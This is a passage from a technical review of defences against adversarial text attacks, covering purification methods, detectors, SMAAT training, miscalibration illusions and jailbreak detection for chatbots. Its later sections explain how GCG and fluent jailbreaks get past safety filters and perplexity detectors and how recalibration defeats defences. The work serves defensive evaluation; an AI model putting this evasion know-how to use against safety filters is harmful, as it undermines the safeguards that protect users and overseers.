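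One example from Li and colleagues shows the correction step by step. The attack changed "Manchester United" to "Manchester Nations", which made the classifier label a sports article as world news. After each denoising step, they used BERT's word predictor to translate the hidden states back into words. The label returned to sports after three steps, when "Nations" had become a meaningless "s". "United" reappeared only after five steps, and by then the denoising had also erased some legitimate detail, changing "embarrassing" elsewhere in the article to "the".

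A defence that combines ten copies needs about six times as much computation per text as BERT alone, whereas running all of BERT ten times would need ten times as much.

The next table compares the purification methods on AG News, with BERT as the classifier and TextFooler trying up to 50 candidates per word.

| Method | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Song and Qiu: refilling, average | 19.4% | 34.9% |
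| Gietz and Kalita: refilling, average | 16.5% | 53.5% |
| Gietz and Kalita: refilling, winning label only | 16.5% | 84.0% |
| Moraffah and colleagues: paraphrase | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| Li and colleagues: DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | 10.2% | 84.5% |

The differences between rows are only a rough guide. Li, Song and Qiu let the attacker change the text more, with a minimum similarity score of 0.5, compared with 0.84 for DiffuseDef. Moraffah and colleagues took their undefended figure from Li, Song and Qiu instead of measuring it on their own classifier.

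### Removing the strongest direction in each text

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, also change the final-layer token vectors, but without adding noise or learning what natural vectors look like. Their method, PuRe, puts a text's token vectors into the rows of a matrix $X$, finds the unit vector $v_1$ along which the rows are largest overall, and removes that direction from each row:

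$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\mathsf T}$$

For example, if the token vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), then $v_1$ is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so two vectors that pointed in almost the same direction now point in opposite directions. The method then combines the modified token vectors into one text embedding. Wang and colleagues fine-tune the whole model with this step included, so the classifier learns to work without the removed direction.

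This is nearly the reverse of projection by principal component analysis, which keeps the strongest directions and discards the weak ones. The method also finds a separate direction for each text from that text's own token cloud, whereas TMD's manifold describes how texts differ from one another, so the method doesn't assume that text embeddings lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that vectors spread evenly in all directions give an attacker fewer weak spots to exploit.

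On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, PuRe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and under PWWS from 13.8% to 36.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. PuRe had the smallest average loss of accuracy under attack in all six main text-classification comparisons, though its lead on MRPC was only 0.1 points. These results are for full test sets, while those for most of the other defences in this section are for samples of 1,000 texts or fewer.

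The method was much less effective for Qwen2.5, a left-to-right language model. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing three raised it to 13.2%, and removing five raised it to 13.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that left-to-right models have several dominant directions, whereas models like BERT have one.

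### Detecting a text by refilling it

A defender who can't repair an altered text may still be able to detect that it was altered. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector called MLMD, which masks each word in turn and uses RoBERTa to generate the three most likely replacements. A text of $n$ words therefore produces $3n$ refilled versions. MLMD classifies all of them and flags the text as adversarial if the share that keep the original label is below a threshold.

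The argument for this method relies on the off-manifold conjecture. Masking is supposed to push a text off the manifold, and refilling is supposed to bring it back. A natural text should return to roughly where it started and keep its label, while an adversarial text should land somewhere new, often with a different label.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on samples of 500 normal and 500 adversarial texts. For BERT on AG News, it classified 98.3% of the texts correctly when the attack was TextFooler, 95.9% for PWWS and 93.8% for DeepWordBug. Accuracy on IMDB was 93% to 96% for the four attacks they tried.

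Half the texts in these tests were adversarial, which is unlikely in normal use. If only one text in 1,000 were adversarial and the detector classified 98% of each kind correctly, only about 5% of the texts it flagged would be adversarial. The tests are useful for comparing methods, but a detector that does well in them could still reject many legitimate reviews. Choosing the threshold also requires a collection of known adversarial texts.

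A comparison with WDR, an older detector, suggests that returning to the manifold adds little when the classifier is BERT. WDR measures how the classifier's scores change when a special token replaces each word, without filling the gap with a natural word. Against the two word-substitution attacks on BERT, WDR's accuracy on AG News was 96.4% and 97.0%, while MLMD's was 95.9% and 98.3%. On IMDB, their accuracies differed by at most 0.3 points. Filling the gap with a natural word helped much more for some other classifiers. For ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, MLMD detected PWWS attacks on IMDB with 94.7% accuracy and WDR with 80.1%.

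Fragility could explain these results just as well as the manifold can. An adversarial text whose label depends on a few substitutions will lose that label when the detector masks them. Zhang and colleagues say TextFooler's texts are easy to detect because they lie close to the decision boundary. If fragility is the explanation, the detector would tend to miss attacks that go well past the boundary and to flag sincere reviews with mixed opinions.

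Refilling every word takes a lot of computation. In the data used by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), an average IMDB review has 215 words and needs 645 classifications. Their paper, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found that at least 70% of the words contribute almost nothing to the detector's decision. They identify the important words by the gradient of the classifier's loss, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's vector. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the words.

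The new detector, GradMLMD, masks only the 30% of words with the largest gradients, which reduces the number of classifications for an average review to 195. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was mostly within 0.5 points of MLMD's and dropped noticeably in only five of the 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack. This fits both explanations, because attackers also focus on the words the classifier is most sensitive to.

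### Training on displaced embeddings

SMAAT, the method that Altinisik and colleagues developed from their layer measurements, uses the estimated dimension only to choose which layer to perturb during training. Adversarial training usually perturbs the input vectors, but SMAAT perturbs the layer with the lowest relative dimension, on the theory that more perturbations there will leave the manifold. In BERT and RoBERTa, this is the last layer.

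Let $t$ be the embedding at the chosen layer, $y$ the correct label and $g_\theta$ the part of the network that follows. Training minimises the loss $\ell$ under the worst disturbance $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{t,y}\left[\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(t+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

For each text, SMAAT searches for the worst $\delta$ with five gradient steps. It freezes the earlier layers, so in BERT it retrains only the classifier that reads the CLS vector. The search does not have to backpropagate through the whole network, and the method takes 25% to 33% as much GPU time as standard adversarial training. Unlike TMD, it adds no operations when classifying a new text.

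The table gives average accuracy under PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. It includes the undefended accuracy from both papers.

| Dataset and model | Undefended, Nguyen and Luu | Undefended, Altinisik and colleagues | TMD | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 35.4% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 73.5% |
| IMDB, BERT | 3.3% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 67.4% |
| Yelp, BERT | 9.0% | 8.0% | 35.4% | 75.9% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 41.0% | 30.5% | 59.7% | 76.9% |
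| IMDB, RoBERTa | 1.8% | 3.8% | 59.6% | 72.9% |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 22.0% | 15.7% | 63.6% | 82.6% |

The TMD figures in the two papers are identical, although the undefended figures differ by up to 10.5 points. Altinisik and colleagues therefore appear to have copied TMD's results instead of running the defence on their own classifiers. A fair comparison would apply both defences to the same fine-tuned model. SMAAT leads by 13 to 41 points, so different starting models probably don't explain the whole gap. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points.

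SMAAT also protected safety filters, the classifiers that block harmful requests to a chatbot. The attack was GCG, which optimised a 20-token string for each request. On the AdvBench collection, the ordinary BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT filters recognised none of the altered harmful requests. With SMAAT, they recognised 100%, 99.2% and 97.5%. The gains were less even on HH-RLHF, a larger collection. RoBERTa rose from 0.3% to 96.8%, but BERT rose only from 26.4% to 51.6% and DistilBERT from 6.5% to 39.5%. These figures cover only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked anything ending in a strange string would also score well.

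In a test on document search, an attacker planted 50 passages designed to appear in the results for many questions. Without SMAAT, 26.1% of questions had none of these passages in their top ten results. SMAAT raised that share to 85.7%.

### Is it the manifold or the last layer?

There is a good reason to connect SMAAT with the manifold. Suppose the retrained part is a linear classifier with score $w \cdot t + b$, and $y$ is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The worst disturbance then runs parallel to $w$ and reduces the margin $y(w \cdot t + b)$ to

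$$y(w \cdot t + b) - \varepsilon|w|$$

Any part of $w$ that points off the manifold makes $|w|$ larger without helping to separate natural reviews, so training tends to shrink that part. If training removed it completely, the shortest successful attack would become longer by a factor of $|w|/|Pw|$, just as it would with perfect projection onto a flat manifold. SMAAT could therefore achieve during training what TMD attempts for each new text, without learning the manifold's shape.

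However, the same formula favours a wide margin for any embeddings, whether or not they lie near a manifold. So we can't tell from SMAAT's success on BERT alone whether the manifold explains it or whether retraining the last layer helps in general.

Altinisik and colleagues provide further evidence from applying adversarial training at different layers of BERT on Yelp. Robustness to TextFooler increased with depth, as did their estimate of how far adversarial texts lie from the manifold. But later layers are also closer to the output, so this result doesn't show whether dimension or the layer's position explains the increase in robustness.

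The stronger evidence comes from models whose estimated dimension is lowest near the input. For an image classifier and for Llama 2 on SST-2, adversarial training at the last layer was no better than ordinary training. As the manifold account predicts, then, last-layer training is not enough in general. But these models differ from BERT in many ways besides where their estimated dimension is lowest, and the estimates depend on comparing layers, which Schulte and Rügamer consider unreliable.

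A model whose lowest-dimensional layer is in the middle would provide a better test. If dimension determines how well the method works, perturbing that layer should work better than perturbing the first or last. Researchers could also perturb BERT's last layer in two separate experiments, one using only the main directions of natural embeddings and the other using only the remaining directions. If the manifold account is right, training on perturbations in the remaining directions should provide most of the protection.

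The retrained classifier might also resist attacks because it returns more extreme probabilities. All three word-substitution attacks use those probabilities to choose words, and MaskPure's voting rule shows how much accuracy a defence can gain by hiding them. Comparing the probabilities for the same texts before and after SMAAT would show whether more extreme probabilities contribute to its results.

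## Would the gains survive an attacker who knows the defence?

Most of the accuracy figures for TMD, the text purifiers and SMAAT come from tests against PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. These attacks use the probabilities a classifier returns to guide their search, and they make no adjustment for a defence. If a defence makes those probabilities uninformative, the attack can fail even though many altered texts would still fool the classifier. An adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, might find those texts.

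### Fewer errors or a harder search

Let $A(x)$ be the set of altered versions of a text $x$ that the rules of the test allow. The robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the share of texts for which it gives the correct label $y$ to every one of these versions:

$$R = P\big(f(x') = y \ \text{ for all } x' \in A(x)\big)$$

Experiments instead measure accuracy under attack, the share of texts for which one particular search finds no error. If the classifier always gives the same text the same label, every error the search finds is real, but it may miss others, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on $R$. A defence can raise this accuracy by removing errors or by making the search miss more of them.

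An attacker's search can easily miss texts that the model would misclassify. Nguyen and Luu's limits for AG News allow 16 replacements with 50 candidates each, which gives roughly $10^{40}$ versions of an average article before the similarity limit excludes some. The attacker could query the model only about 2,650 times, so the attack depends on the model's output probabilities to guide the search.

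Suppose deleting "moving" from a review lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.93 to 0.81, while deleting "plot" lowers it only to 0.92. An attacker who sees these probabilities will replace "moving" first. If the defence rounds every probability to 0 or 1, both deletions seem to have no effect. If it adds random noise of about 0.1 to each probability, the attacker will often pick the wrong word. But the altered review that fools the classifier still exists, and an attacker who finds it some other way can use it.

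### The illusion of robustness

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much a defence can appear to gain without correcting a single error. They worked with the classifier's logits, the raw scores $l_c$ that it converts into probabilities, and divided them by a number $T$ called the temperature:

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

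A low temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a high one makes them nearly equal. Neither changes which logit is largest, so every text keeps its predicted label.

The classifier was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and the texts were sentences from film reviews. A low temperature raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98%. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS.

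Rounding is a likely reason. Suppose the correct label's logit leads by 3.5, and deleting a word reduces the lead to 2.5. At $T = 1$ the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.92. At $T = 0.1$ the leads become 35 and 25, and single-precision arithmetic rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. Without rounding, rescaling would preserve the order of the probabilities when there are two classes, and TextFooler mainly needs their order. Rounding would also explain why a very high temperature had much less effect. The average probability was then 0.5000007, but small differences survived, and accuracy under TextFooler rose only to 21.0%.

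Raina and colleagues exposed the illusion by recalibrating the classifier, so that about 90% of the predictions it made with 90% confidence would be correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. They chose the temperature that best fitted a set of labelled texts, ran the attack on the recalibrated copy, and tested the resulting texts on the original classifier. Accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.8%.

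Developers can accidentally create the same illusion. Some adversarial training methods rescale the gradient at every step, and Raina and colleagues found that this makes the classifier extremely confident. One such method, DDi-AT, had shown promising results on images. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Classifier | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | not needed |
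| Ordinary training, low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD with rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC with rescaled gradients | 54.3% | 15.1% |

PGD is a standard form of adversarial training, and ASCC is one of the defences that Nguyen and Luu compared with TMD. After recalibration, none of these methods was clearly better than ordinary training against this attack.

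Raina and colleagues also produced a smaller but real gain by training the classifier at a high temperature. The classifier then has to push its logits further apart to fit the labels, which makes them harder to reverse. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy after recalibration rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by one point.

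### What TMD's random draws could do to a search

Raina and colleagues name TMD among the defences that researchers should check for this illusion. TMD could disrupt an attacker's search by producing extreme probabilities, and also by using random draws to generate the embeddings from which it picks the closest. Nguyen and Luu do not say whether TMD makes new draws for every query or reuses the same ones.

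If the defence made new random draws for each query, the same review would get a slightly different probability each time. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting an important word lowers the probability by 0.02. The difference between two queries would then have a standard deviation of 0.07, so the attack would rank the words largely by chance. Averaging 50 queries for each version of the review would reduce that standard deviation to 0.01, but Nguyen and Luu's limit was 50 queries per word for the whole attack.

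New draws could also make TMD look weaker than it is. If each query had a 0.1% chance of a random error, an attack that used all 2,650 queries would have a 93% chance of producing at least one. The attack stops when the label changes, so that error would count as a success even if TMD classified the same text correctly on nearly every other attempt.

If the draws were instead fixed, TMD with 100 draws and 50 pieces could produce at most 5,000 embeddings, and so at most 5,000 different sets of probabilities. Replacing a word would change the probabilities only if it changed which piece TMD chose or which generated embedding was closest, so the attack would face many ties.

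In both cases, the generated embeddings should resemble those of typical reviews, and the classifier is probably very confident about typical reviews. Its probabilities may therefore be close to 0 or 1 for most inputs. Recalibration would only partly solve this, because it can't restore differences that the projection has removed.

Random draws alone don't stop BERT-Attack. In Nguyen and Luu's comparison of generators, the version of TMD with a connected generator also used random draws but gave almost no protection. Flattened probabilities could still explain why a generator with separate pieces protects the model. A connected generator can return embeddings between the positive and negative groups, where the probabilities are informative. A generator with separate pieces removes those intermediate values, which could correct the label, hide the route to the decision boundary, or both.

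### Old attacks and a simple defence

The attacks are also dated. Wang and Lin (2025) point out in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* that TextAttack, the software library used to test TMD and SMAAT, contains only attacks developed before 2021. OpenAttack, another common library, has none from after 2020. A defence published in 2022 or later can therefore score well on the standard tests without being tested against any attack developed after it.

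Wang and Lin compared seven existing defences and a new variant of one of them on the full test sets of six datasets. Training at a high temperature, which Raina and colleagues had proposed, gave the best results. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 6.6% without a defence, 8.6% to 10.7% with three kinds of adversarial training, and 41.6% with a training temperature of 10. The new variant, which raises the temperature slightly when the classifier is uncertain, reached 43.3%. With two classes, it can raise the temperature from 10 to only about 10.35, so something else may explain the small improvement. High-temperature training took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, while the slowest adversarial training took 6.3 times as long on the same dataset.

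The advantage was much smaller on commonsense reasoning. On SIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations, the new variant kept 63.0% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, compared with 58.0% for the undefended model and 62.3% for the best adversarially trained model.

Wang and Lin attribute the success of high-temperature training to better calibration, but they ran the attacks with default settings and do not describe any recalibration. Without it, a classifier trained at a temperature of 10 gives extreme probabilities when used at a temperature of 1, because it has learned widely spaced logits.

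We can estimate the size of the problem because both teams tested DeBERTa on the same collection of film-review sentences. In Wang and Lin's tests, a training temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of 38 points. Raina and colleagues found a gain of only 8 points after recalibration, even with a training temperature of 200. The versions of DeBERTa and other training details may differ, but the gap suggests that most of the 38 points could be illusory. A simple defence can outperform more elaborate ones on a standard benchmark without making the model much more robust. A similar score for a manifold defence is therefore weak evidence that projection works.

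The benchmark also reports how many queries an attack needs. For a newer embedding model on SST-2, high-temperature training raised TextFooler's average from 91 to 163 queries. Wang and Lin take a higher number to mean that a model is harder to attack. That is true for an attacker limited to a fixed number of queries, but the average would rise whether the defence had removed errors or only hidden them.

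### The record of image defences

Researchers have already tested projection defences for images against attackers who know the defence, and the defences, including MagNet, mostly did badly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that some image defences had seemed robust only because they obstructed the search for adversarial examples. The paper left open how far an attack could reduce the accuracy of Defense-GAN, whose design TMD applies to embeddings, but a later study reduced it to 3%. That study then used its attack for adversarial training and obtained the most robust classifier of handwritten digits known at the time.

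Defences based on diffusion models are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it along with any adversarial change. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026) describes adaptive attacks that break DiffPure, including one by Kang and colleagues that reduced robust accuracy by 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

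*Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* reports a more favourable result. Its purifier combines manifold learning with a probabilistic model and needs no adversarial training. According to the paper, it can provide robustness even when attackers know that the defence exists. But designing an attack around a defence takes more than knowing it exists, and MagNet and Defense-GAN also looked strong until someone designed attacks for them.

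### Text purifiers without an adaptive test

The corresponding tests are missing for text. Alotaibi and Ahmed catalogued fifty papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences, including DiffuseDef, MaskPure and the refilling method of Li, Song and Qiu. They found no published adaptive diffusion-based attack that had broken any of these defences, which they describe as "unaudited". Their search covered only work involving diffusion models, so it could have missed other kinds of adaptive test, and it did not cover TMD, which uses a GAN.

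The lack of a successful attack is weak evidence of robustness if nobody has seriously tried to find one. MaskPure already gives a specific reason for doubt because about 30 points of its accuracy depend on the voting rule. That rule replaces the probabilities with 1 and 0, so recalibration can't undo it. An evaluator could instead collect the texts that fool the version with averaged probabilities and check how many also fool the version that returns only the winning label. If most do, the extra 30 points come from hiding the probabilities.

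DiffuseDef would be easier to test thoroughly than MaskPure, because it works on continuous vectors, as image purifiers do, while MaskPure turns its output back into words.

### What SMAAT's tests show

Altinisik and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the four kinds of attack in their evaluation of SMAAT, but they label none of their results as adaptive. The closest is the test on safety filters, in which the attacker tailored the strings to each filter instead of reusing ones that had worked on another model. This is a harder test, but the attacker used the standard GCG procedure and did not adapt it to SMAAT's training method.

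An experiment on AdvGLUE is more informative about the illusion of robustness. AdvGLUE is a collection of ready-made adversarial texts, some written by people, covering 17 kinds of attack. A defence can't disrupt the search for texts that already exist, so any gain has to come from correct answers. On four of AdvGLUE's datasets, SMAAT raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 45.1% for BERT and from 27.5% to 39.6% for RoBERTa. FreeLB++ reached 42.5% for BERT and 37.1% for RoBERTa.

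These gains of 6 and 12 points suggest that SMAAT corrects some errors, but they are far smaller than its gains of 39 to 69 points against live attacks on AG News, IMDB and Yelp. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and AdvGLUE includes changes to whole sentences. Still, larger gains against live attacks are what we would expect if SMAAT disrupted the attacker's search.

SMAAT could easily cause such a disruption by accident. In BERT it retrains only the final classifier, and multiplying its weights and biases by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. The labels stay the same, but the probabilities become extreme. Recalibrating the classifier before the attack would show whether this happened, and would take little computation.

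The published version of this work, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to text generation and again reported higher robustness.

### How much a real attacker can do

The image results may exaggerate the danger for text, because an attacker can change text only in discrete steps, and the change in the embedding that would fool the classifier may not match any permitted text. This is a good reason to expect higher robust accuracy for text than for images, but it doesn't show that the measured figures are correct. A single news article has far too many permitted versions to check them all. Discrete steps also make the evaluator's search harder, so failing to find a successful attack is weaker evidence that none exists.

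Defenders can also reply that many real attackers can only send queries to the model. If text that fools a classifier is hard to find by search, the classifier may be hard for these attackers to fool in practice. A company could make the search harder by limiting the number of queries, blocking accounts that send many near-identical texts, and returning only a label.

Raina and colleagues note that an attacker can recalibrate a model by querying it with ordinary texts, which would look harmless. Tuning the temperature directly to the attack takes many similar queries, which the service is more likely to detect. Both methods need the logits, so neither would work as described against a service that returned only labels. An attacker could still search for adversarial texts on another model and try them on the protected one. DDi-AT's accuracy fell when Raina and colleagues tested it on texts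 found against the ordinary classifier, but not as far as it did with recalibration.

Hiding probabilities can therefore have some practical value, but it doesn't require a manifold. A company can return only labels from an ordinary BERT classifier at no extra cost. If TMD or MaskPure protects no better than that classifier, its projection or refilling step adds no protection.

### What a convincing evaluation would include

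A convincing evaluation would separate corrected errors from missed ones. For the defences discussed here, it would include the following tests:

- Recalibrate the defended classifier, run the attacks on the recalibrated copy, and test the resulting texts on the original.
- Give the undefended classifier the same kind of output as the defended one, such as labels only, and attack both with the same budget.
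- If the defence is random, classify every successful adversarial text many times with new draws and report how often it still works. Repeat the attacks with averaged probabilities so that noise alone can't stop them.
- Test the defence on existing collections such as AdvGLUE, and on texts found against other models.
- Have independent researchers design an attack with full knowledge of the defence, including the generator in TMD and the denoising layer in DiffuseDef. Increase its budget until accuracy stops falling.
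- Ask people whether the successful texts keep their original meaning, since an altered review that really has become negative is not a classifier error.

For small changes, a mathematical guarantee could complement these attacks. The attacks give an upper limit on robust accuracy and the guarantee gives a lower limit, so the true value lies between them.

A manifold defence also needs a test of whether the manifold is responsible for the gain. If TMD works by correcting embeddings that have left the manifold, the texts that still fool it should mostly lie close to the manifold or be projected onto the wrong piece of it. Nguyen and Luu's distance $d_G$ could measure how close they lie, and the code that $Q$ assigns would identify the piece. Projection would not explain the gain if many of the texts that fool TMD were as far from the manifold as those that fool the undefended classifier, and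 TMD had projected them onto the right piece.

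## Does the idea carry over to large generative language models?

TMD protects a model that chooses between a few labels, whereas a chatbot generates text. The usual attack on a chatbot is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak can still count as an adversarial example. If a chatbot refuses to help with a burglary, an attacker rewrites the request until the chatbot complies, though a human would recognize it as the same request. An ideal projection would move the embeddings of the rewritten prompt back to those of the plain request, and the chatbot would refuse again.

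Correcting embeddings is harder in a generative model than in a classifier of film reviews. A classifier like BERT's reads one vector, but a generator uses the vectors of all the prompt's tokens, in every layer, each time it writes a new token. Correcting the last token's vector in one layer leaves the rest of the attack in place. The corrected vectors also have to lead to a sensible answer. TMD can replace a review's embedding with that of a similar review, but a chatbot that did this with prompts would answer a different question from the one the user asked. A separate classifier in front of the chatbot, like the filters trained with SMAAT, avoids both problems. But many jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, and a separate classifier doesn't solve that problem.

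### Fluent attacks

The manifold of natural text includes threats, crime novels and requests for dangerous instructions, because people write all of these. It also includes jailbreaks that people write, such as a harmful request presented as a scene for a novel. Natural jailbreaks are also easy to produce in bulk. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Varun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a language model can turn a request that a chatbot refuses into related, natural questions that get past the chatbot's safety training.

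A defender could instead learn the manifold of harmless prompts. Harmful requests would then lie off the manifold by definition, but the defender would have to learn to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones, which is a classification problem. The off-manifold conjecture would not help with this, because it concerns the difference between natural and unnatural text.

Naturalness is a better guide to machine-optimised attacks such as GCG, whose added strings are often gibberish. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a filter from the frequencies of adjacent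 token pairs in a trillion tokens of text. It rejects a prompt if any eight-token stretch contains pairs that are too rare, and its threshold lets through 99.9% of natural text.

The filter stopped most prompts from GCG and from PRS, an attack that tries random token replacements. But both attacks kept most of their success when they accepted only replacements that passed the filter. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate fell from 28% without the filter to 24%, and PRS's fell from 89% to 82%. These adapted prompts need not be natural, because the threshold is permissive and a filter that checks only pairs can't detect nonsense made of common pairs.

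Other attacks aim for fluency from the start. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 harmful requests with optimised endings from five attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the three most fluent attacks. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. The perplexity of the whole prompt scored 0.46 to 0.51 on six models, which the matching made almost inevitable. The highest perplexity in any short window scored 0.77 to 0.91.

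Their own detector adds up small signs of strangeness along the prompt. At each token it computes the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is, and expresses it as a deviation $Z_t$ from the typical entropy in the chatbot's fixed instructions. It then updates a running total

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ passes a threshold. If the tokens of an optimised ending are on average only half a unit above normal, none of them stands out, but after 40 tokens the total has grown by 20. AUROC was 0.82 to 0.91. On Llama 2, adding up ordinary per-token surprise in the same way worked even better than entropy (0.92 against 0.88), so the gain comes mainly from the accumulation.

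Even fluent machine-optimised endings therefore leave statistical traces. But every attack in this test consisted of a plain harmful request followed by an optimised ending, and the detector relies on the change between the two. A request rewritten as a whole may contain no such change.

The off-manifold conjecture for text is about embeddings, and a fluently worded prompt may still have unusual ones. There is little evidence on this. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes jailbreaks as subtle, structured changes to otherwise normal processing, with no general disruption of the model's internal vectors. If that is right, jailbreak embeddings will often be close to those of natural text, so a detector has to use an embedding's position relative to different kinds of natural prompt.

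### Following a prompt's neighbours through the layers

*Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (MTK) is a detector of this kind. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that a jailbreak usually combines a harmful request with wording that makes the model accept it. They therefore expect its embedding to resemble those of harmful requests in some layers and those of harmless prompts in others. In their example, jailbreaks from the AutoDAN attack were closest to harmful requests around layers 16 to 20 and moved closer to harmless prompts after about layer 22.

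MTK first builds a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts and stores the last token's vector for each prompt at every layer. The harmful prompts are plain requests, so the defender needs no examples of jailbreaks. A quarter of the harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?"

For a new prompt, MTK sorts all 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by their distance from it. Let $R_\ell(i)$ be the position in layer $\ell$'s list of the $i$-th nearest harmless prompt. The prompt's score at that layer is the average position of the ten nearest harmless prompts:

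$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} R_\ell(i)$$

If the ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless, their positions are 1 to 10 and the score is 5.5. If 20 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless prompts are at positions 21 to 30 or later, and the score is at least 25.5. The scores from all the layers form the prompt's trajectory. Positions are easier to compare between layers than distances because distances grow with depth.

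An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, then checks whether the trajectory is unusual. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and marks a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. MTK trains the forest only on the trajectories of harmless prompts and sets the alarm threshold to allow a chosen rate of false alarms.

The name suggests a manifold, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the embeddings lie on one, but the procedure doesn't depend on that assumption. It looks for nearest neighbours, which any set of points has. MTK doesn't estimate a dimension, learn a surface or measure how far a prompt lies from natural text. If the nearest harmless prompts were 100 units away and the nearest harmful ones 110, the score could still be 5.5, even though the new prompt was far from everything in the bank.

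MTK also needs the harmful half of the bank, because without it the ten nearest reference prompts would always be harmless and every score would be 5.5. So although the outlier detector is fitted only to harmless trajectories, each trajectory already contains a comparison between harmless and harmful prompts. This makes MTK closer to a nearest-neighbour classifier applied at every layer than to a test for leaving a manifold.

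### How well the detector works

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B against ten jailbreak attacks. MTK had the best AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 model-attack combinations and averaged 0.94. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge prompts, had the next best average, about 0.85. MTK's weakest result was 0.835, against the SAA attack on Vicuna, where a detector that uses only the last layer scored 0.976. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for today's chatbots.

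MTK's most useful result is that it rarely flagged harmless prompts containing alarming words. On Llama-2-7B, it detected 95% of GCG jailbreaks, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of these alarming but harmless ones. SelfDefend flagged 55% of the alarming but harmless prompts. MTK's advantage comes partly from its reference bank, which includes 200 alarming prompts from OR-Bench, the same collection as the test prompts. Giving the other detectors OR-Bench examples lowered most of their false alarm rates too, and SelfDefend's fell to 26%, but several detectors then missed more jailbreaks.

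The harmful side has a similar overlap. AdvBench supplied the requests behind all the jailbreaks and about a third of the harmful reference prompts, so a jailbreak might be flagged because it resembles a reference prompt from the same source. The overlap seems not to matter much, since when Zhang and colleagues drew all the harmful references from a single collection, the average AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.885 with AdvBench and 0.884 with SafeRLHF.

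Average AUROC over three attacks rose from 0.838 with a bank of 200 prompts of each kind to 0.938 with 800, but fell to 0.906 with 1,600. If the neighbours traced the shape of a manifold, more of them should have traced it more accurately. The drop suggests that the default bank size happens to suit these test attacks.

Most prompts to a chatbot are harmless, so its operator would also need a false-alarm rate far below 5%. The table shows the share of GCG jailbreaks that MTK detects under stricter limits on that rate. It also includes HiddenDetect, another detector that uses a model's internal vectors, for comparison.

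| False alarms allowed | MTK | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% |

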